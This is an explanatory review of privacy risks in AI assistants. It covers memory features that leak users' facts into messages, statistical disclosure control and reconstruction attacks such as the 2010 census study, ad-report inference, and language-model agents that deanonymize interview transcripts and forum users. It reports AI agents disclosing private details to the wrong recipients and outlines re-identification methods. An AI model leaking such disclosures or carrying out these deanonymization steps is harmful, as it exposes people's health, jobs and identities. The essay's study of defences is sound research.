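These figures are worst cases by design. They count a fact as leaked if it appears even once where it doesn't belong, in any task, over five attempts at each. If a fact has probability p of slipping into one message, its chance of appearing in at least one of n independent messages is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 50, that is about 40%. GPT-5's 25.1% is therefore a cumulative rate, not the share of its messages that leaked something. The rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% only when the researchers ran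 each task five times. The cumulative rate matters to long-term users because one email to the wrong person is enough to leak a fact.

A weakness of the test is that GPT-5 supplied the labels for what was appropriate and was also one of the models tested, though the researchers kept only labels that stayed the same across three simulated attitudes to privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that labels are missing for a large part of the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

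Newer models vary widely in how often they leak information. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks involving a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps. On average, the agents leaked something inappropriate in 67.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of tasks and included the required information in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included the required information in 96.6%. The researchers had searched for tasks that made other models leak, so the rates are useful for ranking agents but a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, the results show that a capable model can be fairly discreet, but that capability alone doesn't make it so.

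Such scores can rest on debatable judgments. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check his to-do list and send "the remaining" items to Nora, who wanted a status update. The agent sent all twelve, including the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. The scorers counted this as a leak, but all twelve items did remain, so the agent had done what the user literally asked.

Assistants with several users can also show information to the wrong person. In *PiSAs* (2026), adding memory to such a system made its work more complete by 14 to 25 percentage points, but the share of cases in which information became visible to the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%.

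### A pregnancy and an email to the manager

Suppose a woman asks an assistant in April, "I'm ten weeks pregnant. Which hay fever tablets are safe?" She has told nobody at work. The memory feature saves a note, "pregnant, due in November". Three weeks later she writes, "Ask my manager if I can work from home on the 14th." The software adds the note to her request, and the model drafts a message that gives her pregnancy as the reason: "As I'm expecting a baby in November, I'd like to work from home on the 14th."

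She mentioned the pregnancy to get medical advice, but the email would disclose it to someone with power over her pay and promotion. The email needed only the date and the request. A promise from the assistant in April to keep the pregnancy between them would have made no difference, because the memory feature saved the fact without that condition. She can delete the sentence about the pregnancy if she reads the draft, but an agent with access to her email may send the email before she sees it.

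Deleting the note may not be enough, because notes that are harmless on their own can together reveal a sensitive fact. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 fictional cases in which such a fact emerged only when several conversations were combined. In this woman's case, one conversation might contain the date of an appointment, another a booking code, and a third that such codes belong to an antenatal clinic. They then asked the model to do an ordinary task that did not need the sensitive fact and told it not to volunteer private details. With six different memory systems, the model still stated the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, and in 22.9% when it had the full history. The model was small, with 9 billion parameters. Larger ones may do better, or may do worse because they are better at combining the clues.

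A blanket ban on health information in work emails would not work for her either. In the summer she will ask for an email to HR about maternity leave, and that email has to mention the pregnancy.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for the provider to keep separate memories, such as one for health chats and one for work chats. The assistant then wouldn't see the note about the pregnancy when it handles the request about the 14th. But she would have to explain the pregnancy again when she writes to HR, and a question about flying to a conference while pregnant belongs in both memories. Splitting can also make notes unintelligible. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* gives the example of notes that call a man "he" and depend on an earlier note for his name.

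A more flexible approach gives each task only the facts it needs. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) compared several memory systems on 729 message-writing tasks. They then added a rule to their own system, MilaMem, under which a language model checks each memory before the assistant receives it and passes on sensitive details only if the task clearly needs them.

| Memory available to the assistant | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful and leak-free |
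|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Recent history, word for word | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the rule | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The rule nearly halved the leaks and lowered helpfulness by about five points, which seems worthwhile. Without the rule, every memory system in the test produced fewer answers that were both helpful and leak-free than an assistant with no memory. The assistant's model ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made the results worse, since Mireshghallah and colleagues found that reasoning reduced leaks in one pair of models.

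The provider can also apply a rule before anything reaches memory. With instructions such as "Do not retain the user's health information", MilaMem later recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost about 15% of the facts it was allowed to keep. Even a rule that worked perfectly could have serious consequences for the pregnant woman. It would keep her pregnancy out of the email to her manager, but the assistant would also have no record of it the next time she asked about a painkiller.

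Checking messages before sending them reduced their usefulness much more in Goel and Gurevych's test. A separate model removed private details from each draft, and leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%. The share of drafts with the required information also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about the task and cut too much.

These filters are language models too, so they can make the same kind of mistake as the assistant. Ordinary access controls are more predictable. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes limiting memories by audience before the model receives them. A model can't repeat a note it never received, but someone has to decide in advance who may see each note. The clinic example shows how hard that is when each note looks harmless on its own.

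Better instructions can reduce leaks without making an assistant leave out information the task requires. When Goel and Gurevych made three agents list the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, leaks in the tasks the agents attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents included the required information more often. In earlier work, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5 shared less of everything under stricter instructions. The wording may explain the difference, since their strictest prompt demanded the absolute minimum, while Goel and Gurevych's prompt made the agents consider who would read the message.

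Training can also help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training a small model for contextual integrity reduced its rate on CIMemories from about 26% to below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning for harmless goals, such as helpfulness, can make a model lose its discretion with memories. A provider would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever it updates the model.

The woman could also ask the assistant to forget the pregnancy. In the HEAMS tests, MilaMem carried out 47% of such requests, Letta 19% and the other three systems none. Some of those failures come from how the researchers connected the systems. For example, Mem0 has a deletion function that the test did not use. Even when MilaMem carries out a request, it only hides the memory from later searches, and the original words stay in its raw log.

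## How can published totals expose one person?

A published total can reveal a user's pregnancy without containing their name or anything they typed, which makes the leak harder to notice than an assistant mentioning the pregnancy in an email to their manager. Statistical offices have struggled with this problem for decades, because they promise people confidentiality and then publish detailed tables about them. A provider that promises to use chats "in aggregate only" also needs the methods these offices use to do both, known as disclosure control.

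Suppose a company gives its 100 employees a wellbeing assistant. The provider promises that the employer will see only a dashboard with the total number of people who asked about each subject.

### Small groups and subtraction

The simplest protection is a minimum group size, where the publisher releases no figure about fewer than, say, ten people. This stops a manager from looking up a team of one, but if two published totals differ only by one person, she can still subtract them to find that person's figure.

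Suppose the dashboard shows that 12 of the 100 employees asked about antidepressants. The manager then filters out anyone who joined this month, which removes one person, and sees 11 of 99, so she knows the newcomer asked. If the count had stayed at 12, she would know that he hadn't. A minimum group size of ten, or even ninety, wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are larger. Statisticians call this differencing, and it works on averages too. If ten people earn €50,000 on average and nine of them earn €49,000 on average, the tenth earns €500,000 − €441,000 = €59,000.

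The publisher could refuse to release figures for two groups that differ by fewer than ten people. But that rule compares only two groups at a time, and three or more totals can combine to isolate one person. For example, subtracting the totals for men and for women under 60 from the total for all staff leaves the total for women aged 60 and over, and there may be only one. The publisher would have to test each new figure against every combination of the old ones, and it may not know about figures that someone else has released.

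Suppression means leaving risky cells of a table blank. Imagine a larger company with three offices, whose publisher blanks any count below five:

| Office | Anxiety | Back pain | Sleep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 2 | 9 | 29 | 40 |
| York | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Hull | 11 | 18 | 21 | 50 |
| Total | 27 | 48 | 75 | 150 |

Only the 2 for anxiety in Leeds falls below the limit. If the publisher blanks just that cell, a reader can recover it from the row (40 − 9 − 29) or the column (27 − 14 − 11). So the publisher has to blank other cells too, which is known as complementary suppression. Blanking the 9 beside it protects the row, and blanking York's 14 protects the column. But York's row then has a single gap, which a reader can fill by subtraction, so the publisher has to blank York's 21 as well. The publisher has withheld four of nine counts to hide one, and a reader can still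 work out that the Leeds anxiety count lies between 0 and 11.

Suppression removes much more data when tables are detailed. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) report in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that the US Census Bureau tried its 1980 suppression rules on the tables that states use to draw voting districts. The rules blanked up to 83.8% of the cells, even without complementary suppression. States could not have drawn districts of equal population from what remained.

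### Rounding, swapping and k-anonymity

Rounding sometimes hides small differences. If the dashboard rounds to the nearest five, 11 and 12 both become 10, so the totals don't reveal that the newcomer asked about the subject. But 12 becomes 10 while 13 becomes 15, and a manager who knows that the two groups differ by one person can then work out both exact counts. If that person did ask about the subject, this happens for one in five starting counts. A publisher can instead round up or down at random, but if the dashboard makes a new random choice each time, a manager can reload the page many times and average the results to estimate the exact count.

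Statistical offices also swap records before counting them. In 2010 the Census Bureau exchanged some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere, so a reader could not be sure that a person who stood out in a small area's figures really lived there. The tables still add up because every record is counted once. Choosing how much to swap is hard, because a little swapping leaves most records in place and a lot badly distorts local figures.

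K-anonymity sets a minimum group size, k, for every combination of potentially identifying characteristics that appears in a dataset, such as age band, sex and office. Nobody can then tell, using those characteristics, which record in a group belongs to a given person. But if every record in the group contains the same answer, that person's answer is still revealed. If a hospital has 20 nurses on its night shift and the published figures show that all 20 asked about sleeping pills, a colleague who knows that Anna is one of them can infer that she asked. A publisher can withhold figures of 0% and 100%, but 19 out of 20 is almost as revealing.

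The Census Bureau would not necessarily count this as a breach. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents in the 2020 census identified as White. Anyone can guess a particular resident's race with 96.7% confidence, even if she never returned her form. In the Bureau's view, disclosure control should prevent only inferences that depend on a person's own record. A stricter rule would also prevent publishing the finding that smoking causes cancer, since it reveals something about every smoker.

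By this test the manager's subtraction is a clear breach, because the newcomer's own record produces the difference between 12 and 11. Anna's case is harder, because her 19 colleagues' records would have exposed her even if the dashboard had left hers out. The disclosure rule has arguably done its job, even though she is still exposed.

### Rebuilding a whole dataset from counts

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an outsider can rebuild nearly an entire dataset from counts if there are enough of them and they are accurate enough. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof.

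There are n people, and each person i has a secret bᵢ that is 1 if they asked about antidepressants and 0 if they did not. An attacker knows who the people are but not their secrets. She can request the count for any subset S, which is the sum of bᵢ over everyone in S. The publisher adds error to protect the secrets, so each count may be wrong by up to αn, where α is the maximum error as a share of n.

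In the first theorem, she requests the count for all 2ⁿ possible subsets. She then picks any list of guesses that fits all the answers to within the permitted error. By the theorem, her list is wrong for at most 4αn people. With an error of 5%, she gets at least 80% of the secrets right.

To prove this, suppose her list were wrong about more than 4αn people. Some have a secret of 1 where she guessed 0, and the rest have the reverse, so one of these groups must contain more than 2αn people. Say it is the first. The true count for that group is more than 2αn, while the count from her list is zero. But she requested the count for every subset, including this one, and both counts are within αn of the answer she received. They can therefore differ by at most 2αn, which is a contradiction.

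She couldn't carry this out in practice, since 100 people have about 10³⁰ subsets. Dinur and Nissim's second theorem is more worrying because its attack uses only a number of random subsets proportional to n. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds a list that fits the answers. If each answer is off by at most E = αn, the list is wrong for at most some constant times E² people, so the attack works when E is well below √n. For 10,000 people √n is 100, so errors of around 100 could defeat this attack, but errors of 5 probably wouldn't.

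A minimum group size does nothing against it, because a random subset contains about half of all the people.

Both theorems assume an attacker who can choose her subsets freely and who knows everything about the people except one fact. Both assumptions are weaker than they look. Cohen and colleagues point out that she never has to ask about anyone by name, because she can use counts over combinations of ordinary characteristics, such as the number of people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. They also report that some of them successfully used such methods against Diffix, a commercial system built to answer statistical queries privately. Simple histograms are much harder to exploit. *Anonymization*, a review article, still treats the attacker's background knowledge as an important limitation of versions of the attack that use ordinary statistics.

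An employer has that background knowledge. If a dashboard lets a firm of 400 people filter by 8 departments, 5 pay grades, 4 age bands, 2 sexes and 3 sites, and each filter can also be left open, there are 9 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 3,240 possible counts for each subject, about eight times the number of employees. Many of the counts would fall below the minimum group size, but plenty would not. The risk is far lower when a provider publishes a few thousand worldwide figures about a billion users, because those are too few numbers to determine many people's secrets.

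Adding just enough error to prevent reconstruction isn't enough to protect privacy either. Cohen and colleagues describe a publisher that throws away a random half of the records and computes everything from the rest. No attacker could rebuild 75% of the secrets, since half are gone, but the people in the remaining half could still lose all their privacy.

### The 2010 US census

The largest demonstration of reconstruction is the Census Bureau's attack on its own tables. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion figures from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for each of the 308.7 million people it counted. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, and some blocks had one resident. The Bureau considered aggregation and swapping enough to protect these tables. But when it released individual records, it published only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer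 than 100,000 people.

The study began as a check on whether this difference in treatment made sense, and its final version appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025. Most of the team had worked for the Bureau. They treated each figure in 34 published sets of tables as an equation about the unknown people on a block. Commercial software then searched for a list of people whose sex, age, race and ethnicity satisfied all the equations.

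One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gave that person's race, another the sex and age group, and a third the ethnicity, so anyone could combine them to learn that he was a non-Hispanic White man aged 25 to 29. Another block, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and researchers proved that only one list of people fits its tables. Twelve of the people on that list are Black, and the only man aged 67 to 69 is White. A neighbour who knew his age and address could work out his answers on race and ethnicity from the published tables.

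The uniqueness of the list matters because Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, raised an early objection that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, so finding one proved nothing. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how much any two reconstructions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the reconstructions could not differ at all. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ. An outsider can repeat this calculation from public data to learn which blocks she has rebuilt correctly.

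These figures use 38 age groups. The reconstruction matched the census responses for 91.9% of people by age group but only 46.6% by exact age. The records the attacker rebuilds with certainty come from the file after swapping, so some may describe households that really lived somewhere else.

### How much of it is chance?

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) made the best-known criticism. The Bureau had reported at the time that 46.48% of its reconstructed people matched a real person on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. To estimate how many would have matched by chance, Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks, drew ages and sexes at random, and found someone with the drawn combination 52.6% of the time. They then gave each person the most common race and ethnicity on the block, which is correct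 for 77.8% of people. Together, the two steps would match 40.9% of people on all four characteristics, not far below the Bureau's figure.

They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was higher in larger blocks, where real reconstruction should work less well but chance matches are more common.

In reply, Abowd and colleagues said that the simulation let many guesses match the same real person, which inflates the rate, while their own method uses each person only once. But they accepted part of the criticism. They had linked the reconstructed records to names and addresses from commercial databases to infer people's race and ethnicity. Averaged over the whole country, 41.2% of these inferences were right, compared with 45.9% for guessing the most common answer on the block.

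Their main answer was that the average is the wrong measure, because guessing the majority answer is always wrong about people who differ from the majority, and published tables can expose those people. The team therefore looked at the 3.36 million people who differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived on a block with just one possible reconstruction. The table shows how well an attacker would do against this group if she already had accurate names, addresses, sexes and ages.

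| Basis for the attacker's inference | Inferences made | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer on the block | 2.42 million | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's answers | 2.42 million | 20.2% |
| Records rebuilt from the 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 95.2% |
| Rebuilt after a test that swapped 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 97.4% |
| Rebuilt after a test that swapped 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 77.9% |
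| Rebuilt after the Bureau's 2020 method | 0.67 million | 21.8% |

Chance can't explain the third row. The attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million people for whom a guess based on their neighbours would nearly always have failed. Ruggles and Van Riper seem right that the headline match rate proved little, but the Bureau also seems right that its tables exposed people. Those exposed are less than 1% of the population, but they are the people the protection was meant for.

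The rows on swapping show that it helped little. The 5% test protected people even less than the Bureau's actual swapping in 2010, which had concentrated on households that stood out. Swapping half of all homes still left the attacker right three times in four, and it made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 method did. That method adds random noise to the figures, calibrated to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the results. It cut the attacker's success rate to roughly that of a random guess. Critics including Ruggles and Van Riper object that the noise makes the data less useful for research.

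It is less clear whether anyone would bother to mount such an attack. Ruggles and Van Riper note that race, age and sex are not very secret and are often available from voter registers. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, found no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from census data. Abowd and colleagues respond that race was only an illustration, and that people may care more about whether the tables reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they did not try to reconstruct those facts. They could also measure their 95% success rate only because they had the confidential answers to check against.

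An attacker would have more to gain from exposing someone in chat data, because people tell an assistant things that are in no voter register.

### What advertisers can learn from their reports

An advertiser's campaign report is also a table of totals, and the advertiser chooses whom it covers. In 2010, Facebook's executives promised that advertisers would get no personal information about the people who saw or clicked their ads. Korolova tested that promise that spring and summer by posing as an advertiser (*Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, 2011).

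One of Korolova's targets was a friend who had hidden her birthday on Facebook from everyone else. Korolova knew the friend's workplace and college, and that no one else at the workplace had gone to that college. She created identical ads for women matching both facts, each aimed at a different age from 33 to 37. Only the ad for 35-year-olds received views, so the friend was 35. This cost a few cents, and the friend didn't have to click on anything. Korolova used the same method to correctly infer the sexual orientation of a woman she was not friends with, who had shared it only with friends.

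She called this inference from impressions, and it needs several things to hold at once:

- The targeting options must be able to single out one person.
- Facebook must use the hidden fact to decide who sees an ad, and must apply the advertiser's criteria exactly.
- The person must log in often enough to see the ad.
- The system must treat the competing campaigns equally.

Facebook met all four conditions. Korolova's other attack, inference from clicks, could uncover things that a person had never posted. An ad shown to one man might offer confidential marriage counselling, and a click would suggest that he was interested. For ethical reasons she tried only harmless versions, such as asking whether someone was hiring for his team.

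Within a week of hearing from Korolova, Facebook introduced a minimum group size by discouraging advertisers from running campaigns that would reach fewer than about 20 people. Korolova thought an attacker could get round this by creating more than 20 fake accounts that matched the target's known details. The attacker would know which views came from those accounts and could subtract them from the report. She did not test this, but in 2018 Faizullabhoy and Korolova showed that privacy violations and ads aimed at single people were still feasible with Facebook's newer tools.

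Companies have since proposed systems that use differential privacy to add noise to campaign reports, so that no single view or purchase shows up. These systems directly address Korolova's first attack. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) argues that advertisers would still learn a great deal about groups.

Their example is a company that sells meal kits. It shows one audience two ads, one with a toddler and one without. If the toddler ad sells more, the audience probably contains many parents. The company can then test a new question on those parents, and so on. Noise doesn't prevent this, because it hides individuals while preserving the overall result the advertiser wants. The results become more personal when the advertiser supplies the audience, for example by uploading its mailing list. Hogan and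 colleagues imagine a science-fiction book club whose members turn out to have an unusually high rate of cancer. That finding would be about particular people whose names the advertiser already has, much like the nurses on the night shift, rather than a general truth about science fiction.

They also prove a theorem. They call an advertising system useful if it tends to show people more relevant ads, people respond more to such ads, the system tends to credit sales to the right ad, and its reports still support a statistical test. Any system that is useful in this sense, and whose reports use differential privacy, must reveal something about some characteristic of an audience. The noise only makes the advertiser collect more data. If n people are enough to tell two hypotheses about an audience apart 83% of the time without noise, then a noisy system can do it 77% of the time with fewer than

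(100n / ε) × T

people. Here ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the privacy protection, with smaller values meaning more noise, and T is 1 if the private system targets ads as accurately as the other and larger if it doesn't. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.5 and T = 1, the limit is 200,000 people. That's a lot for a local shop and not much for a national brand. In a simulation the gap between the two kinds of system narrowed as campaigns grew.

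The theorem doesn't show which characteristic leaks, and it may be something as mundane as a preference for quick dinners. The theorem also depends on a model in which relevance works as the industry hopes.

### Could this work on an assistant's ads?

An assistant that chooses ads based on conversations, as ChatGPT does by default in the United States, partly meets one of Korolova's conditions, because private information affects who sees an ad. Say a manager wants to know whether one employee has been asking ChatGPT for help with job applications. She could run an ad for a CV-writing service and check the number of views. She could learn something from that number only if several other conditions were also met.

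She would need to aim the ad at the employee alone, through an uploaded list of contacts or some combination of location and interests. If advertisers could choose only broad subjects, she would need one so unusual that nobody else would raise it. The system would also have to show the ad only to people who had mentioned a job search, or a single view would be weak evidence that he had. He would have to be on a plan with ads and use the assistant during the campaign, and her bid would have to win. The report would need to give exact counts for each campaign, even when they were small. A minimum audience size would make this harder, but fake accounts could help her meet it. They might be easier to make convincing than fake Facebook profiles, since typing a few questions about CVs would be enough.

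The click version only requires her to write an ad that mentions his town and trade and links to a page she controls. A click would be weak evidence, but it might be enough for a suspicious manager.

Advertisers may now send OpenAI purchase data, which could allow another kind of differencing. A shop could send a list of buyers, learn how many of them saw its ad, and then send the same list without one customer. If the total fell by one, the shop would know that this customer had seen the ad, and might infer something about what she had been discussing. This would work only if the system accepted both lists and returned exact totals for the same campaign. A provider could prevent it by adding noise to the totals or by refusing lists that are nearly identical.

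None of this evidence comes from an assistant. Korolova and her later co-author tested Facebook, and Hogan and colleagues proved their result for a model of advertising and checked it in a simulation. OpenAI's rule against ads beside sensitive conversations would block some of the worst cases. The inference about groups is harder to rule out because it doesn't depend on singling anyone out. To make it, an advertiser needs only two versions of an ad, a system that matches ads to people reasonably well, and a count of the responses to each version.

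## Can conversations stripped of names be traced to their authors?

A de-identified chat is harder to protect than a total across many users because it still consists of one person's own words. Researchers were linking de-identified records back to the people they came from, which they call re-identification, long before chatbots.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained hospital records of Massachusetts state employees after a state agency had removed the names. The records still gave each patient's ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The Cambridge voter list, which Sweeney bought for $20, gave the same details, and by comparing the two she found the governor's medical records. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) she estimated that those three details single out 87% of Americans.

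In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each account name. Within days New York Times reporters had traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. The same year Netflix published film ratings by nearly half a million subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *How to Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset* (2006), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that knowing a few of a subscriber's ratings and their rough dates was usually enough to find the rest in the data. They matched two subscribers to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

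In each case, a few ordinary details together matched only one person. A ZIP code with 10,000 residents has about 58,400 possible combinations of sex and date of birth (2 sexes × 365 days × 80 years). If the residents were spread evenly over them, the chance that a given woman shared hers with none of the other 9,999 would be (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or about 84%. If no one else shares them, anyone with a second list that pairs the same details with names can identify her.

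### What language models changed

These attacks needed data in tables or a patient human reader. Suppose a woman tells an assistant, "My year 11s did badly in the physics mock, and I've got the robotics club to run. I'm still tired after the kidney transplant." Software that looks for names and places would find nothing to remove. A good investigator could probably identify her, but it might take hours, so few people would have tried it on thousands of chats.

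Language models can now do the investigator's work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide it into four steps:

1. A model extracts clues from the text. Here they are a physics teacher, an English or Welsh secondary school (from "year 11") and a robotics club.
2. A search finds candidates. If the attacker has a database of known people, software turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and picks the nearest ones. Otherwise the model searches the web, perhaps for schools that entered a robotics contest.
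3. A stronger model compares the best candidates with the text and picks one or none.
4. The model rates its confidence, and the attacker discards the weaker matches.

An attacker who gets a name at the end also learns about the transplant.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic removed some identifying details from 1,250 interviews that its model Claude had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, and published them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, focused on the 125 interviews with scientists, which Claude began by asking the scientist to describe a recent research project.

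Li used a model to find the 24 interviews, out of 125, that mentioned published work. She then had a model with web search look for the publications. In seven cases the search returned a match marked very high confidence, and Li confirmed six by hand, which is a quarter of the 24 interviews and about 5% of all 125. A paper with several authors only narrows the search for the interviewee, but some of the six works were theses or dissertations, which have one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes, and typing requests into ordinary chatbots worked about as well.

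Li told Anthropic the day after the release and asked it to take the data down, at least temporarily, and get new consent. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the dataset's description but left the data online. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson said Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

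Anthropic's defence is reasonable on purpose limitation. In its original announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that all participants had consented to public release, so publication was a stated purpose. But Li points out that the company has not disclosed the full consent process, and that the interviewer assured people in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept that promise by naming nobody, but participants may have taken it to mean that nobody could identify them. Some of the scientists also became identifiable only gradually, as the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out more details.

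Lermen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, used their own method to try to identify the same scientists from their interviews. They selected 33 interviews in which people discussed past research. Their agent named 11 people. The team judged nine of the names correct and ruled out the other two because the transcripts contradicted the named person's academic profile. In the other 22 cases, the agent refused or gave no answer.

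No one outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so neither study can prove its matches are correct. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a similar attack on all 1,250 interviews and kept a match only if repeated runs mostly agreed on the same person. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than a check against participants' real identities, because a model can make the same mistake several times.

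### Tests with known answers

To measure success, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and account handles, but left in employers, universities and interests. An agent then searched the web for each person.

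The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), misidentified 25 and gave no answer for 86. (These add up to 337, and the paper does not account for the remaining user.) Of the 251 identifications it made, 90% were therefore correct. The other 10% named someone who had not written the posts, which could be serious for that person if the posts described a crime or an affair. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

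The test favours the attacker because people who link their forum account to their CV have little interest in hiding, and they probably mention their employer more freely than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still be similar for real targets, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about them.

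But precision also depends on how many targets can be found at all. If a share π of the targets have a matching profile somewhere, then

precision = π × T / (π × T + π × F + (1 − π) × N)

where T is the share of findable people the attacker names correctly, F the share of findable people it names wrongly, and N the share of unfindable people to whom it gives any name. Suppose T is 45% and both F and N are 0.5%. If everyone is findable, precision is 99%. If only one target in a hundred is, it falls to 47%, and more than half of the names are wrong.

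An attacker can respond by accepting only the surest matches. In a test that split Reddit users' histories into two halves and tried to rejoin them, Lermen and colleagues report that an attack could still find about 9% of the findable people at 90% precision, even when only one target in 10,000 was findable. That claim goes beyond their data, because such precision would require the attack to wrongly match fewer than about one unfindable person in a million, and the test included only 5,000 of them.

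The comparison with older methods is more reliable than any one figure, because old and new methods were tested on the same easy targets. In another experiment, the team started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set at 99% precision, an adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1% of the people. Comparing lists of numbers found 4.4%, and adding a model that reasoned about the best candidates found 45.1%.

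People who have written more are also easier to trace. When researchers tried to link users' comments across film communities on Reddit, their attack matched 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both communities and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision.

### Does masking the text help?

Wen and Li tested defences on invented interviews based on real people. For each of 822 people who had described themselves in Reddit's "Ask me anything" forum, they gathered facts from web pages the person had linked to and had a model write an interview about AI at work. Reviewers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges could not tell the invented interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

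The five best set-ups each identified 47–48% of the people. Professors were the easiest group to identify and actors the hardest, presumably because a professor's specialism and publications are on the web, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. Three models identified 15–28% of people without web search, using only what they had learned in training, so taking down a web page doesn't protect someone from a model that has already learned from it.

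The researchers then altered 143 of the interviews and repeated the attack. The table shows the average share of people identified across 12 set-ups and the share identified by Kimi K3, one of the strongest models.

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Software masks names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
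| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks removes telling passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| False details replace true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose only interviews that at least one set-up had already identified. The people were also unusually public, and the model that wrote the interviews was told to include as many facts as it naturally could. The differences between the rows are more informative. Masking, the standard method for releasing chat data, left most people exposed because ordinary phrases about a job, a project or a span of years still gave clues to who they were. False details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and researchers studying the interviews would be working with false information.

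Wen and Li also instructed the models not to identify anyone. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, but the right person's name still appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. An attacker can leave out the instruction, and can run a model like Kimi K3 on their own computers, where no provider monitors its use.

### Can the provider relink its own chats?

A provider that removes names from a chat may still hold the rest of the user's history, which offers better clues to the author than the web does. Pham, Sheils and colleagues studied services that forward people's questions to a provider without revealing who asked (*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, 2026). They used two collections of real chats and let an attacker compare each anonymous chat with older ones whose authors it knew.

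The attack correctly linked at least one chat to its author for 50–75% of the known users of AI coding agents, and for up to about 10% of the known users in ordinary chats with OpenAI's models. Random guessing would have succeeded for at most 5% and 1%, respectively. Rewriting the text to disguise its style barely changed the results.

The coding test included only about 30 known users. For ordinary chats the attack was also too unreliable to act on, since it wrongly matched about 10% of the people the provider did not know. If half of the users were new to the provider, it would produce at least as many false matches as true ones. But the method was simple, and a provider could do better with more history. OpenAI keeps de-identified copies of some chats after users delete the originals. If a user keeps chatting, the company could compare the new text with the old copy. Nothing suggests that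 it does this, but users have only the company's assurance that it doesn't.

### How the law tests anonymity

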